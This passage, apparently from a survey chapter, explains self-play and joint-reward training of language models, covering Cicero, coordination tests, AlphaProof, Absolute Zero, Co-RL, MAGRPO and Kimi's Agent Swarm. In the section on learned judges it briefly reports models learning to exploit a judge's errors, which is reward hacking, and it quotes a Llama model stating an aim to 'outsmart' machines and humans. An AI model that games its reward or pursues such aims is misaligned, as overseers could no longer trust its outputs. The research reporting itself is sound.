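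A more general remedy is to subtract a penalty for departing from human behaviour. Let τ be a policy that imitates people, known as the anchor, and u(π) the expected reward of the agent's own policy π. The agent then maximises

u(π) − λ · KL(π ‖ τ)

The second factor, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities in π are from those in τ, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. For a single decision, the best policy is

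π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(u(a) / λ)

where u(a) is the expected reward of action a. An action that people never take has τ(a) = 0, so the agent never takes it either, however well it would work between two copies. If two actions earn the same, the agent keeps the proportions in which people choose them.

Suppose people in the two-door game choose the left door 60% of the time. Under plain self-play, a pair that starts with random choices is equally likely to end up at either door. With the penalty and λ = 0.5, both agents end up choosing left 87% of the time, whatever policy they start from. Their rate is higher than people's because a partner who is slightly more likely to go left makes left the better choice, which strengthens the tendency. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is too weak to rule out an equilibrium at the right door, but agents that start from the human-like policy still end up at the left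 one. With a very large λ, they would choose left 60% of the time, as people do.

### Cicero

Meta's work on Diplomacy is the most prominent application of this idea. In the game, seven players, each controlling a European power, negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. Only one power can win outright, but players need allies to make progress, and no agreement is binding.

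In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained an agent without human data to play a version of Diplomacy that has no messages. The method produced superhuman play in a two-power version of the game. In the seven-player game, the agent's strategy was incompatible with that of agents trained on human games because they had found different equilibria, much as separately trained pairs pull different levers.

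The team then added the penalty for departing from human play. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) reports a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, in which two agents trained this way had higher average scores than every other participant who played more than two games.

Cicero, which Meta presented in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (2022), also negotiates in English. Before each message, a planning module predicts the other players' moves from the board and the conversation so far. It applies the penalty for departing from human-like play when it predicts these moves and when it chooses Cicero's own, so that the plan works with human players. The module passes the planned moves for Cicero and the recipient to a language model with 2.7 billion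 parameters, which writes a message that fits them. Separate filters then discard messages that are nonsensical or would damage the plan.

Cicero's language model learned from human messages in about 40,000 online games. Self-play trained the part of Cicero that chooses moves, and the penalty kept those moves compatible with human play. Rewards from the game never changed the part that writes, so its English couldn't drift.

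Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league against 82 people. Its average score was 25.8%, more than double its opponents' average of 12.4%, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. This is strong evidence that a program trained partly by self-play can coordinate with unfamiliar people in their own language. But no version without the penalty played in the league, so the result doesn't measure how much the penalty contributed. The tournament without messages is better evidence of the penalty's contribution, because it involved no language model.

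### Do language models already share conventions?

Modern language models have all learned from enormous amounts of human text, much of it the same, so they might share enough conventions to coordinate without special training. Recent tests suggest that they coordinate when the text of a task points clearly to one solution, but not when the choice is arbitrary or two clues conflict.

Hayler and colleagues tested leading models in nine small games. In Cat & Dog, Alice sees an animal that a wall hides from Bob. She can switch a light on or leave it off without losing points, remove the wall and lose 5 points, or end the game for 1 point. If the game continues, Bob can guess the animal or opt out for 0.5 points. The pair gains 10 points if he guesses correctly and loses 10 if he is wrong. If both know whether the light means "cat" or "dog", they earn 10 points. Strangers can't know this, so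 they should remove the wall, which lets Bob guess correctly and leaves them with 5 points.

In one set of tests, each of five models wrote programs that played both roles. The models were told in their prompts that a program would have to play with independently written partners. The table shows the programs' average reward for all five models and for two of them. The last row gives the average when the prompt also included a warning against arbitrary conventions.

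| | With itself | With another program by the same model | With programs by other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Five models** | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |
| **Five models, with warning** | 5.50 | 4.55 | 4.46 |

Random guessing would earn 0 on average, so the light conveyed essentially no information between different models. Gemini's programs agreed with each other because they always used the same code. Claude's programs often disagreed even with each other, though this result comes from only three pairs.

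The models' reasoning shows how common knowledge can lead to opposite codes. Some put cat before dog, as in the alphabet, and on before off, so they matched "cat" with "on". Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, so they matched "cat" with "off". In German, *Hund* comes before *Katze*, which reverses the alphabetical order of the animals. Models that chose each move directly, without writing a program, made similar mistakes. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro noted that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code, but chose "on" for "cat" and called it the usual one, while GPT-5.2 found the opposite code natural.

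More capable models did not reliably do better. As Alice, Claude Opus 5 removed the wall in 74% of trials when it reasoned at length and never when it reasoned briefly. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it in at most 11% of trials, compared with about 75% for the older GPT-5.2. The much smaller Qwen3-14B almost always made the safe choice.

Shared text helped in a game where the first player signals a card, 1 or 2, by choosing action A or C. Either convention earns 10 if the partner understands it, and a safe third option earns 8. Pairs of programs written by different models averaged 9.53, because nearly all of the programs matched A with 1 and C with 2. Methods like Other-Play, which can't use the order of letters and numbers, would choose the safe option and earn 8. But when Hayler and colleagues used the original version of the game, in which only the reverse convention (A for 2 and C for 1) earns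 10, the average between models fell to 6.48, because some programs followed the payoffs and others followed alphabetical order.

A variation on the lever game caused the same conflict. One lever had a payoff of 1.01, slightly more than the others, and another had a big red arrow pointing to it. Either rule for choosing a lever would work if everyone followed it, but Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the one with the higher payoff.

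Results from full-sized Hanabi are more favourable. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) had 17 language models play in teams of two to five. In one setting, teams of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points and teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3. Mixed teams with one Grok 3 Mini player scored in between, whereas mixing small networks trained by self-play had often ruined the score. Mixing probably did less harm here because neither model had developed a private code with a training partner. But Ramesh and colleagues mixed only these two models, and they let teams that lost all their lives keep their points, which reduced the effect of misunderstandings on the score. The scores are also well below the 22 points that Other-Play agents with card prediction reached with partners they had not trained with.

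None of these tests trained the models on the games with a joint reward, so they measure only what pretraining and the makers' general training provide. The warning in Hayler's prompts worked well in Cat & Dog, where four models that chose their moves directly played in every combination and every pair earned the safe 5. However, the same warning lowered scores in a game that repeats a similar problem for ten rounds, which gives partners time to agree on a code. Two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 96 out of a possible 100 points without the warning, but with it they took the safe option in every round and scored 50.

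## Where the reward comes from when the game is language

A program can determine who won a game of Go, but it can't judge most text that way, so training a language model the way DeepMind trained AlphaZero requires another way to tell good answers from bad ones. Formal proof checkers do this almost without error, but only for mathematics written in a special language. Running code is nearly as reliable and covers other kinds of task. Checking whether models agree, or using a model trained as a judge, is possible for far more questions, but both methods can reward wrong answers.

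### A proof checker as referee

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The user enters commands called tactics, each of which changes the list of statements that still need a proof. Once the list is empty, Lean's core program checks the whole proof.

AlphaProof treats this process as a game for one player. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) defines the state as the known facts and the open goals, and an action as a tactic, written as text. Each tactic receives a reward of −1, so shorter proofs score higher. When a tactic splits a goal into parts that all need proofs, only the longest proof counts toward the score. Splitting a goal into two parts of 6 steps each scores −6, while splitting it into parts of 2 and 9 steps scores −9, even though the second split takes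 fewer steps in total. This rule encourages AlphaProof to divide a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

AlphaProof uses a network with 3 billion parameters to suggest tactics and estimate the value of each state. There are too many possible tactics to list, so the search samples a limited number from the network and tries more along the most important paths.

AlphaProof needed a large stock of problems because mathematics has no single starting point like Go's empty board, from which self-play reaches all other positions. DeepMind had a version of its language model Gemini translate about one million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. A mistranslated problem is still useful for training, because AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove it and Lean checks the result either way. Experts translated competition problems by hand, because a proof of a mistranslated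 problem would be worthless in a competition.

AlphaZero started from random weights, but AlphaProof's network first learned to predict 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, and then to imitate 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs. The main training took the equivalent of 4,000 of Google's chips running for 20 days. The table shows the share of problems AlphaProof then solved from two competitions, excluding the International Mathematical Olympiad's geometry problems.

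| Average chip time per problem | Past Olympiad problems | Putnam problems (undergraduate) |
|---|---|---|
| **2 minutes** | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| **12 hours** | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| **50 days, with extra training** | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| **500 days, with extra training** | 58.3% | 56.1% |

For the extra training, AlphaProof generated many variants of the problem it had to solve, such as simpler or more general versions, and ran its learning loop on them.

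At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved. Each solution took two to three days. It did not solve the two combinatorics problems. A separate geometry program solved a fourth problem, bringing the total to 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point below gold. Hassabis calls AlphaProof the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture, and says an advanced version of Gemini reached the gold-medal standard a year later with an approach inspired by AlphaGo.

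### Running code to check self-made tasks

AlphaProof has no opponent that gets harder to beat as it improves, and most of its problems originally came from people. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes its own problems of suitable difficulty. The model alternates between the roles of proposer, which writes tasks, and solver, which attempts them, and a Python interpreter checks the work of both.

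Each task starts from a short program and an input. Suppose the program squares a number and adds 1, and the input is 3. Running the program gives the output, 10. The solver then has to supply whichever piece is missing:

- Given the program and the input, it predicts the output.
- Given the program and the output, it finds an input. Here both 3 and −3 are correct, because the interpreter only checks whether the program returns 10.
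- Given several inputs with their outputs and a short description, it writes the program. Further examples, which the solver hasn't seen, test whether the program works.

The interpreter rejects programs that crash, use risky software packages or return different outputs when run twice. The researchers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. To set the proposer's reward, the solver attempts the task several times, and its success rate s gives

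r = 1 − s if s lies between 0 and 1, and r = 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1.

The proposer earns a reward of 0.75 for a task that the solver gets right a quarter of the time, and 0.25 for one it gets right three quarters of the time. Impossible tasks earn zero; otherwise, the proposer would maximize its reward by writing only impossible tasks.

The rule also discourages tasks that are almost impossible. Suppose the solver makes eight attempts and each succeeds with probability p. The proposer's average reward is then (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸. At p = 0.05 this is only 0.29, because the solver usually fails all eight times. The average peaks at 0.65, when p = 0.26. As the solver improves, the proposer has to write harder tasks to keep p near 0.26, much as difficulty rises with the learner's skill in Go.

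The researchers started from two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba with 7 billion parameters. They tested the trained models on standard coding and mathematics problems that were not used in the self-play training.

| | Coding | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| **The same after Absolute Zero** | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| **Alibaba's instruction-tuned version** | 56.3 | 37.0 | 46.7 |
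| **Qwen2.5-7B-Coder** | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| **The same after Absolute Zero** | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| **Best rival, trained on 57,000 curated problems** | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |

The coding version scored 1.8 points higher than the best competing model without using any curated problems. The general version only matched Alibaba's own instruction-tuned model, so part of its gain may come from learning to use abilities it already had from pretraining.

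Mathematics scores improved by 10.9 and 15.2 points, although all the practice was in code. Zhao and colleagues contrast this with six models that others had trained on curated coding problems, which gained only 0.65 points in mathematics on average. That average is low partly because four of the six started from the instruction-tuned model, which already scored 37.0 and so had less room to improve. The two that started from the coding version are a fairer comparison. They gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, still far less than Absolute Zero's 15.2.

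It is less clear how much the contest between the two roles contributed. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, the general version still averaged 45.4, so 5.6 of the 7 points remained. Most of the improvement thus came from practising on tasks that a computer could check. The method helped larger models more, adding 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from training on curated mathematics problems.

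The interpreter checks only the answer, not the rest of the text. While working on one task, the Llama model wrote that its aim was "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers took this as a sign that such training still needs human oversight.

### Self-made questions without a referee

A code interpreter can't check an answer to a medical question. R-Zero keeps the two roles but uses no external checker. According to *WIST* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), R-Zero takes its rewards from internal signals, such as how consistently the model answers. If the model makes the same mistake every time, that mistake is rewarded as the correct answer.

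SPICE tries to prevent this by having the model write questions and answers from documents in a curated collection. The solver must answer without seeing the document. WIST does the same with pages from the open web. It divides a subject such as medicine into smaller and smaller topics, searches for pages about them and returns more often to topics that produce questions of medium difficulty. The proposer's reward is highest when the solver succeeds half the time, unlike in Absolute Zero.

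The documents add information that the solver doesn't have, but the model itself writes the answer key, and a program only compares the solver's answer with it. If the model misreads a page, or the page is wrong, the key is wrong.

Li and colleagues compared the three methods on tests of mathematics and general reasoning.

| | Before training | R-Zero | SPICE | WIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B** | 33.3 | 40.6 | 41.8 | 43.1 |
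| **Qwen3-8B** | 42.1 | 45.5 | 46.0 | 46.7 |
| **OctoThinker-3B** | 13.2 | 22.5 | 25.2 | 24.5 |
| **OctoThinker-8B** | 22.9 | 30.6 | 31.4 | 32.6 |

Most of the gain did not require documents. R-Zero, which uses none, improved Qwen3-4B by 7.3 points, compared with 9.8 for WIST. Outside knowledge may matter more in specialised subjects, since WIST improved Qwen3-8B by 14.8 points in medicine when the researchers gave it that subject. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) tests a compromise called R-Few, which shows the proposer a few human-written examples and keeps only tasks of medium difficulty.

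Gains of this size don't prove that the answer keys were right. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which certain models got better at mathematics even with spurious rewards, which don't depend on whether the answer is correct. The training apparently brought out ways of reasoning that the models had learned in pretraining. In another experiment, training on a single problem worked about as well as training on 7,500.

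### Agreement between different models

TTRL trains a model without an answer key by having it answer each problem many times and rewarding the answers that match the majority. This works for a while, but *Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which the majority answers became less accurate late in training and performance collapsed, because each update reinforced the answers the model already gave most often.

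Co-RL, presented in August 2026, uses two models with separate weights. Each model answers the same problem 12 times, and its majority answer becomes the answer key for the other. If the first model's majority answer is 18 and the second's is 20, the first model earns a reward of 1 for each answer of 20, and the second earns 1 for each answer of 18. Each model updates with GRPO, and they exchange no messages.

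When the two disagree, each therefore moves towards the other's answer. A model that gives the same answer almost every time changes slowly, because GRPO has few differing answers to compare, so the less certain model tends to adopt the other's answer. Yang and colleagues analyse an idealised case with one right answer, one wrong answer and equal learning rates. They prove that both models end up right if their initial probabilities of answering correctly add up to more than 1, and wrong if they add up to less than 1.

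| Initial probabilities | Each learns from its own majority | Each learns from the other's majority |
|---|---|---|
| **0.9 and 0.2** | One right, one wrong | Both right |
| **0.7 and 0.2** | One right, one wrong | Both wrong |

The paper emphasises cases like the first row, but the same theorem also implies the second, in which a model that was usually right learns the other's mistake. The dangerous errors are those that both models share. When wrong answers are scattered, voting can do better on real problems than this theory predicts, because the right answer can win with less than half the votes.

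Models from different developers shared such errors less often. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B gave the same wrong answer on 2.4% of problems, compared with 4.4% for two samples from Qwen alone. Exactly one of the two models was right on 31% of problems, compared with 22% for two Qwen samples.

The researchers trained pairs of models on competition mathematics problems without the answers, and gave one model in each pair a reworded version of the problem. The table shows averages over seven tests of mathematics, coding and science.

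| | Before training | TTRL | Trained on correct answers | Co-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-3B** | 42.1 | 47.3 | 47.4 | 49.3 |
| **Llama-3.2-3B** | 38.7 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 43.9 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 50.4 | 54.9 | 57.9 | 58.3 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 44.7 | 46.1 | 47.1 | 47.7 |

Co-RL scored higher overall than training on the correct answers for all four models. For Qwen2.5-7B, the lead came entirely from one science test (31.3% against 24.2%), and training on the correct answers did better on all three mathematics tests. For the other three models, Co-RL was level or ahead on nearly all the mathematics tests as well.

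Co-RL trains two models, so it uses twice the computation of TTRL. To account for this, Yang and colleagues also trained both models separately with TTRL and let each pair vote on eight answers per test problem. The Co-RL pairs still scored 2.0 to 3.1 points higher. Across twelve training runs, models that agreed less with their partners gained more over TTRL. A weaker partner can help too. Qwen2.5-7B reached 57.4 when it trained with the 3-billion-parameter version, and 55.8 when the smaller model was only a fixed teacher.

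Co-RL resembles the game with two doors, since each model is rewarded for matching its partner. Two models that answered "0" to every question would earn the maximum reward. Giving the correct answer is only one way to match, so the method depends on pretrained models being more likely to agree on the correct answer than on any other.

### Learned judges

Majority votes don't work for essays or plans, because two good ones rarely match. A judge, a model that reads an answer and returns a score, can handle these cases. But the policy gradient also reinforces any answer that the judge overrates. If the judge gives correct but hesitant answers an average of 0.7 and confident wrong ones 0.8, the model learns to be confidently wrong. The program that beat KataGo found a frozen network's blind spots by training against it, and a language model trained against a fixed judge is likewise rewarded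 for exploiting the judge's errors. Zhao and colleagues cite this weakness as a reason to rely on an interpreter instead.

Some methods use the model's own confidence as the reward. Yang and colleagues tested two of them, Intuitor and RENT, on Qwen2.5-7B. As training went on, the model wrote excessively long answers, and the rewards within each group became more alike, which left GRPO less to learn from. The model seems to have been learning to satisfy the confidence measure, although models trained with either method still scored about 6 points higher than the untrained model.

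CoMAS has several models discuss a problem while one of them judges the contributions. Starting from the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, it raised the average on seven tests from 56.9 to 58.9, while Co-RL reached 63.0 with half as many models. This suggests that votes work better than judges on questions with short, definite answers, but the two methods also differ in other ways. Test scores can't show whether the models learned to exploit the judge or the judge was just imprecise. To find out, researchers would have to track the judge's scores and an independent measure of quality during training. If the judge's scores rose while quality fell, the models would be exploiting the judge.

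Some methods in this group are called self-play although they contain no game between agents. Zhao and colleagues describe SPIN (self-play fine-tuning) as using the same model to produce the answers and to serve as the reward model. SPIN has no rules that turn two players' moves into a result, so we can infer little about how well it works from what is known about self-play in games.

### The dispute over an AlphaZero for language

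David Silver, one of AlphaGo's developers, and the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton announced an "era of experience" in 2025. Yu and colleagues summarise their position as saying that models should rely less on human supervision and improve through their own experience. Silver also co-wrote the AlphaProof paper, which presents the system as evidence that large-scale learning from experience can produce complex mathematical reasoning. Zhao and colleagues argue that a system more intelligent than people may learn little from tasks people write. Hassabis expects AlphaGo's search and planning, combined with Gemini's knowledge of the world and specialised tools, to be critical for general AI.

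Meta's Diplomacy team had doubts about using self-play without human data to learn to cooperate with people. Those doubts don't contradict the hopes for self-play in mathematics, where AlphaProof needs a correct checker but no guarantee about other players.

Absolute Zero is close to a zero-sum game. Leaving aside penalties for wrong or badly formatted answers, the solver's success rate and the proposer's reward add up to 1 for every task the solver can sometimes solve. But even a perfect equilibrium would only mean that the solver does as well as possible on the hardest tasks the proposer can write. It would not guarantee that the solver does well on problems people set. Negotiations also have no checker and are not zero-sum.

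It is still unclear whether experience teaches language models new abilities or mainly brings out what they learned from human text. The experiment with spurious rewards supports the view that it mainly brings out existing abilities, at least for some models. The best evidence that it teaches new ones is AlphaProof, which by the end of training solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with only 300 simulations each. Earlier versions could not match that even with far more search. But AlphaProof also began with human text and human proofs, and no system described here started from random play, as AlphaZero did.

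Hubert and colleagues also point out that competition problems draw on a fixed library of concepts, while research mathematics keeps adding new ones. Lean can verify that a theorem about a new concept is true, but not that the concept was worth defining.

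## Training several language models on a joint reward

Two language models learned to write a Python program together using MAGRPO (multi-agent GRPO), with one writing a helper function and the other the main function. MAGRPO extends GRPO, which compares several answers from one model, by comparing several joint answers from a team of models.

### One score for a joint answer

Liu and colleagues treat everything a model writes in one turn as a single action. A round of training has five steps.

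1. Each model gets its own prompt, which describes the task and the model's role. In the basic version, no model sees what the others write.
2. Each model writes G answers. The models' first answers together form the first joint answer, their second answers form the second, and so on.
3. A program scores each joint answer.
4. The advantage of joint answer g is its score R_g minus the average score of the group: A_g = R_g − (R₁ + … + R_G) / G. Unlike GRPO, MAGRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation.
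5. Every model updates its own weights with this same advantage, so each becomes more likely to repeat its part of a joint answer that scored above average.

In multi-turn tasks, R_g is the sum of the scores from the current turn to the end. Liu and colleagues use the group average instead of a central critic like MAPPO's because critics that see every agent's action scale badly when an action can be any text.

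Suppose the helper function and the main function each work half the time, and a program scores 1 only if both work.

| Joint answer | Helper function | Main function | Score | Advantage for both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Works | Works | 1 | +0.75 |
| **2** | Works | Fails | 0 | −0.25 |
| **3** | Fails | Works | 0 | −0.25 |
| **4** | Fails | Fails | 0 | −0.25 |

In the second joint answer, training makes a working helper function less likely because the other model made a mistake. But the advantage averages +0.25 for a working helper function and −0.25 for a broken one, so training favors working ones on average. A difference reward or COMA's critic would separate the two models' contributions, but would require extra computation.

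Learning from a joint reward gets harder in larger teams. Suppose each model independently gets its part right half the time, and a joint answer succeeds only if every part is right. A group of four joint answers then contains at least one success 68% of the time with two models, but only 12% of the time with five. Five models would need groups of about 36 joint answers to reach 68%. If no answer in a group succeeds, they all get the same reward, and the models can't learn from comparing them. Partial credit helps. In Liu and colleagues' work, programs earn some reward for valid code even if they pass no tests.

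### Writing and programming in pairs

In the first writing task, two copies of Qwen3-1.7B summarised a Reddit post, one briefly and the other in detail. In the second, they expanded a scientific paper's abstract into an introduction, with one writing the background and the other the methods. The score combined the relative length of the two texts, the vocabulary they shared and the variety of linking words such as "however", but it did not measure the accuracy of the summaries.

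After training, the pair earned 94.5% of the maximum score on summaries and 93.1% on introductions. A single Qwen3-4B model that was not trained on the task earned 36.7% and 44.9%. The comparison included no other trained method, so the gap may be largely because only the trained pair had learned what the score rewards. On introductions, though, even an untrained pair earned 87.7% when the second model read the first one's text.

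The trained pair took 2.1 seconds per task, while the single model took 6.6. Two untrained models working in parallel were just as fast, so the time saving comes from running two small models at once rather than from the training.

The programming experiments include a better comparison, with a single model that was also trained on the task. Liu and colleagues used HumanEval, a standard set of 164 problems, and CoopHumanEval, their own set of problems that two programmers can sensibly divide between them. The table shows the percentage of tests passed.

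| | HumanEval | CoopHumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| **One 7B model, untrained** | 64.8 | 63.4 |
| **One 7B model, trained** | 65.6 | 66.7 |
| **Two 3B models, untrained, in parallel** | 42.5 | 40.1 |
| **Two 3B models, untrained, in sequence** | 56.4 | 55.2 |
| **Two 3B models after MAGRPO** | 61.6 | 71.2 |
| **The same with a second turn** | 68.4 | 75.0 |

Training taught the two small models to write code that fits together, as the pair scored 19 and 31 points higher than the same models working in parallel without training. The pair passed fewer tests than the trained single model on HumanEval but more on the problems designed for sharing.

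In the last row, the pair received outside feedback, such as error reports, before its second turn, so its result is not directly comparable with the single model's. When Liu and colleagues had pairs revise their programs without feedback, the second turn scored about the same as the first.

The pair's disadvantage on HumanEval grew with more attempts. With ten attempts per problem, the trained single model completely solved 85% of the problems at least once, while the pair without a second turn solved 71%.

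The trained models divided the work in several ways. In a problem that required flipping the case of every letter, the helper function converted one character and the main function applied the helper to the whole text. This division fails completely if the helper is wrong. More often, the division was safer, with the main function providing a backup or handling special cases.

### Learning to discuss an answer

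Models can also work on the same answer instead of separate parts. *MAPoRL* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) trained models to discuss a question. Each model first answers alone, then reads all the answers so far and writes a new one. After the last turn, a majority vote decides the final answer.

A learned judge estimates the probability that each answer is correct. A model's reward for an answer depends on the judge's score for that answer and on the average score of all the models' answers in each later turn. For example, suppose a model's first answer scores 0.2, and the group averages 0.7 in the second turn and 0.9 in the third. If all turns count equally, the first answer earns (0.2 + 0.7 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.6. A wrong answer can therefore earn a good reward if better ones follow. In the last turn, each model earns only the score of its own answer, so the reward is not fully joint, unlike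 the reward in MAGRPO.

Park and colleagues mainly used Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.4 billion parameters. They trained two agents together and tested groups of three on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and ANLI, which asks whether one statement follows from another. After training, accuracy rose with each turn of discussion, even on the task the models had not trained on, whereas further turns didn't help untrained models.

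| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GSM8K, untrained** | 67.7% | 68.8% | 64.0% |
| **GSM8K, trained on ANLI** | 67.7% | 71.2% | 72.0% |
| **ANLI, untrained** | 48.2% | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| **ANLI, trained on GSM8K** | 48.2% | 49.9% | 50.7% |

The models improved only when they could read earlier answers. After training on GSM8K, they scored 60.4% to 61.1% when answering its questions alone, compared with 60.9% for the original model. Those earlier answers included their own, so the models may have learned to revise an answer rather than to use a partner's ideas. Training a single model to revise its own answers over three turns would help distinguish these explanations.

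Park and colleagues generated 12,800 discussions between untrained models, selected the best 1,280 and trained a model to imitate them. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by about 11 points in both the second and third turns.

### Training only the coordinator

The Chinese company Moonshot AI chose to train only the coordinating agent in Agent Swarm, a feature of its model Kimi K2.5, rather than train all the agents together. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) explains that this agent, called the orchestrator, can create subagents, write their instructions and assign them tasks that run in parallel. The subagents are frozen copies from earlier in training, and the orchestrator treats their reports as information from its environment.

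The Kimi Team gives two reasons for freezing the subagents: training them jointly with the orchestrator is unstable, and credit is hard to assign. A correct final answer doesn't show that every subagent worked well, since the orchestrator may have ignored a bad report, and a wrong answer doesn't show that they all failed. With the subagents frozen, only the orchestrator learns, so training becomes a one-player problem. The team started with small subagents to save computation and later switched to larger ones.

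The orchestrator's reward has three terms:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, measures how well the system solved the whole task. The first term rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents. Without it, training can end in what the Kimi Team calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator does everything itself. As in the climbing game, the best choice can look poor at first, because an orchestrator that is still bad at dividing tasks may get better results alone. It then never practises dividing them.

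But rewarding the creation of subagents can lead the orchestrator to create many of them without dividing the work usefully. The second term, r_finish, therefore rewards the share of assigned subtasks that the subagents complete. Both extra terms only help the orchestrator get started, so their weights, λ₁ and λ₂, fall to zero during training, leaving the result of the task as the only reward.

The Kimi Team also limits the number of critical steps, a measure of how long a task takes when subagents work at the same time. For each stage, it adds the orchestrator's steps to those of the slowest subagent:

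critical steps = Σₜ (orchestrator's steps in stage t + most steps by any subagent in stage t)

Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to launch three subagents, which need 10, 12 and 30 steps, and one more step to write the answer. The total is 54 steps, but only 1 + 30 + 1 = 32 are critical. If the orchestrator splits the longest subtask into two of 15 steps each, the critical steps drop to 17 and the total stays at 54. Counting only critical steps therefore encourages an even division of the work, but it does little to discourage extra computation, because another subagent that needs no more than 15 steps would add nothing to the count.

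Moonshot compared Agent Swarm with a single K2.5 agent in its own tests. In BrowseComp, agents look for facts that are hard to find on the web, and in WideSearch they collect large amounts of information. Moonshot itself designed Swarm Bench, which includes tasks such as reading more than 100 documents.

| | Single agent | Agent Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| **BrowseComp** | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| **WideSearch** | 72.7 | 79.0 |
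| **Swarm Bench** | 41.6 | 58.3 |

On WideSearch, the swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster, according to the Kimi Team.

Much of the gain on BrowseComp seems to come from how the swarm handles long texts. The single agent automatically failed a task if its text exceeded 256,000 tokens. In another test, the single agent discarded its history when the text grew too long and scored 74.9, which reduced the swarm's lead from 17.8 points to 3.5. Each subagent has a separate working text and passes on only what matters for the task, so the orchestrator's text grows more slowly. The swarm could also do more work, since each subagent was allowed up to 100 steps.

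### Frozen or co-trained partners

None of these scores comes from a comparison of frozen and co-trained subagents. Park and colleagues use a simple game to argue for co-training. Two models play two turns. In the first, each model either shares an unfinished idea and earns 0.3 or gives a conventional answer and earns 0.6. In the second, each earns 1 if both shared and 0.6 otherwise. Each model therefore earns a total of 1.3 if both share, compared with 1.2 if neither does.

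If the partner shares with a fixed probability p, sharing earns 0.3 + p + 0.6 × (1 − p), which exceeds 1.2 only if p is above 0.75. A model trained with a frozen partner that shares 70% of the time therefore learns not to share. If both models learn, each can become more willing to share as the other does. Park and colleagues found the same pattern in calculations for games of 10 and 20 turns. Agents tended to avoid collaborating with fixed partners that collaborated 50% to 70% of the time, but collaborated much more when their partners also adapted.

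Moonshot's subagents do the tasks they receive and don't choose whether to help, so this exact problem doesn't arise. But an orchestrator can only work around the weaknesses of frozen subagents. If their reports leave out information the orchestrator needs, it can change their instructions or do the work itself. Co-trained subagents could instead learn to write better reports.

With co-training, however, each model has to keep adapting to partners that are still learning, and separate models need more memory. Liu and colleagues trained their small models on a single H200, a data-centre graphics processor, in about eight hours per 1,000 steps. When Park and colleagues trained two different models together, they had to load both into memory at once, which limited them to two agents and two turns. Kimi K2.5 builds on a model with 1.04 trillion parameters, so each additional agent with its own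 full set of weights would add another trillion.

One model can play all the roles instead, as in OpenAI Five. This saves memory, but an update that improves the model in one role may make it worse in another.

### Which turn deserves the credit

Freezing the subagents leaves only one model to train, but that model may take dozens of turns to finish a research task. If the reward depends only on the final answer and every turn gets the same advantage, training reinforces useless searches in successful attempts and discourages good searches in failed ones. GRPO has the same problem with the tokens of an answer, since it gives them all the same advantage.

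Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Induced Outcome Potential*, reward each turn separately, without an answer key. Their method has a single agent attempt the same question several times and groups the final answers by meaning. The reward for turn t is

rₜ = q · (log pₜ − log pₜ₋₁)

where pₜ is the probability that the model gives, after turn t, to the answer that the attempt eventually reached. The weight q is larger if many attempts reached that answer and the documents they found support it.

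Suppose q is 0.5 and a search raises the probability of the final answer from 0.1 to 0.4. The search earns 0.5 × log 4 = 0.69. A second search that leaves the probability at 0.4 earns nothing, and a third that lowers it to 0.2 earns −0.35. A turn that leads the model towards a wrong answer can also earn a reward, if that answer is popular and the documents seem to support it.

On seven sets of questions that require searching, this training consistently did better than methods that also use no answer key but reward only the final answer. It did nearly as well as training on the correct answers. To train a team of agents, the method would also have to divide the credit for each turn among them. MARSHAL, a method for training language models on games, also computes advantages turn by turn.

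### Cooperation or more computation

A team of models may do better than one model simply because it writes more text. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that the total number of tokens kept rising as researchers added agents to a software development team, although the number per agent was lowest with about eight agents.

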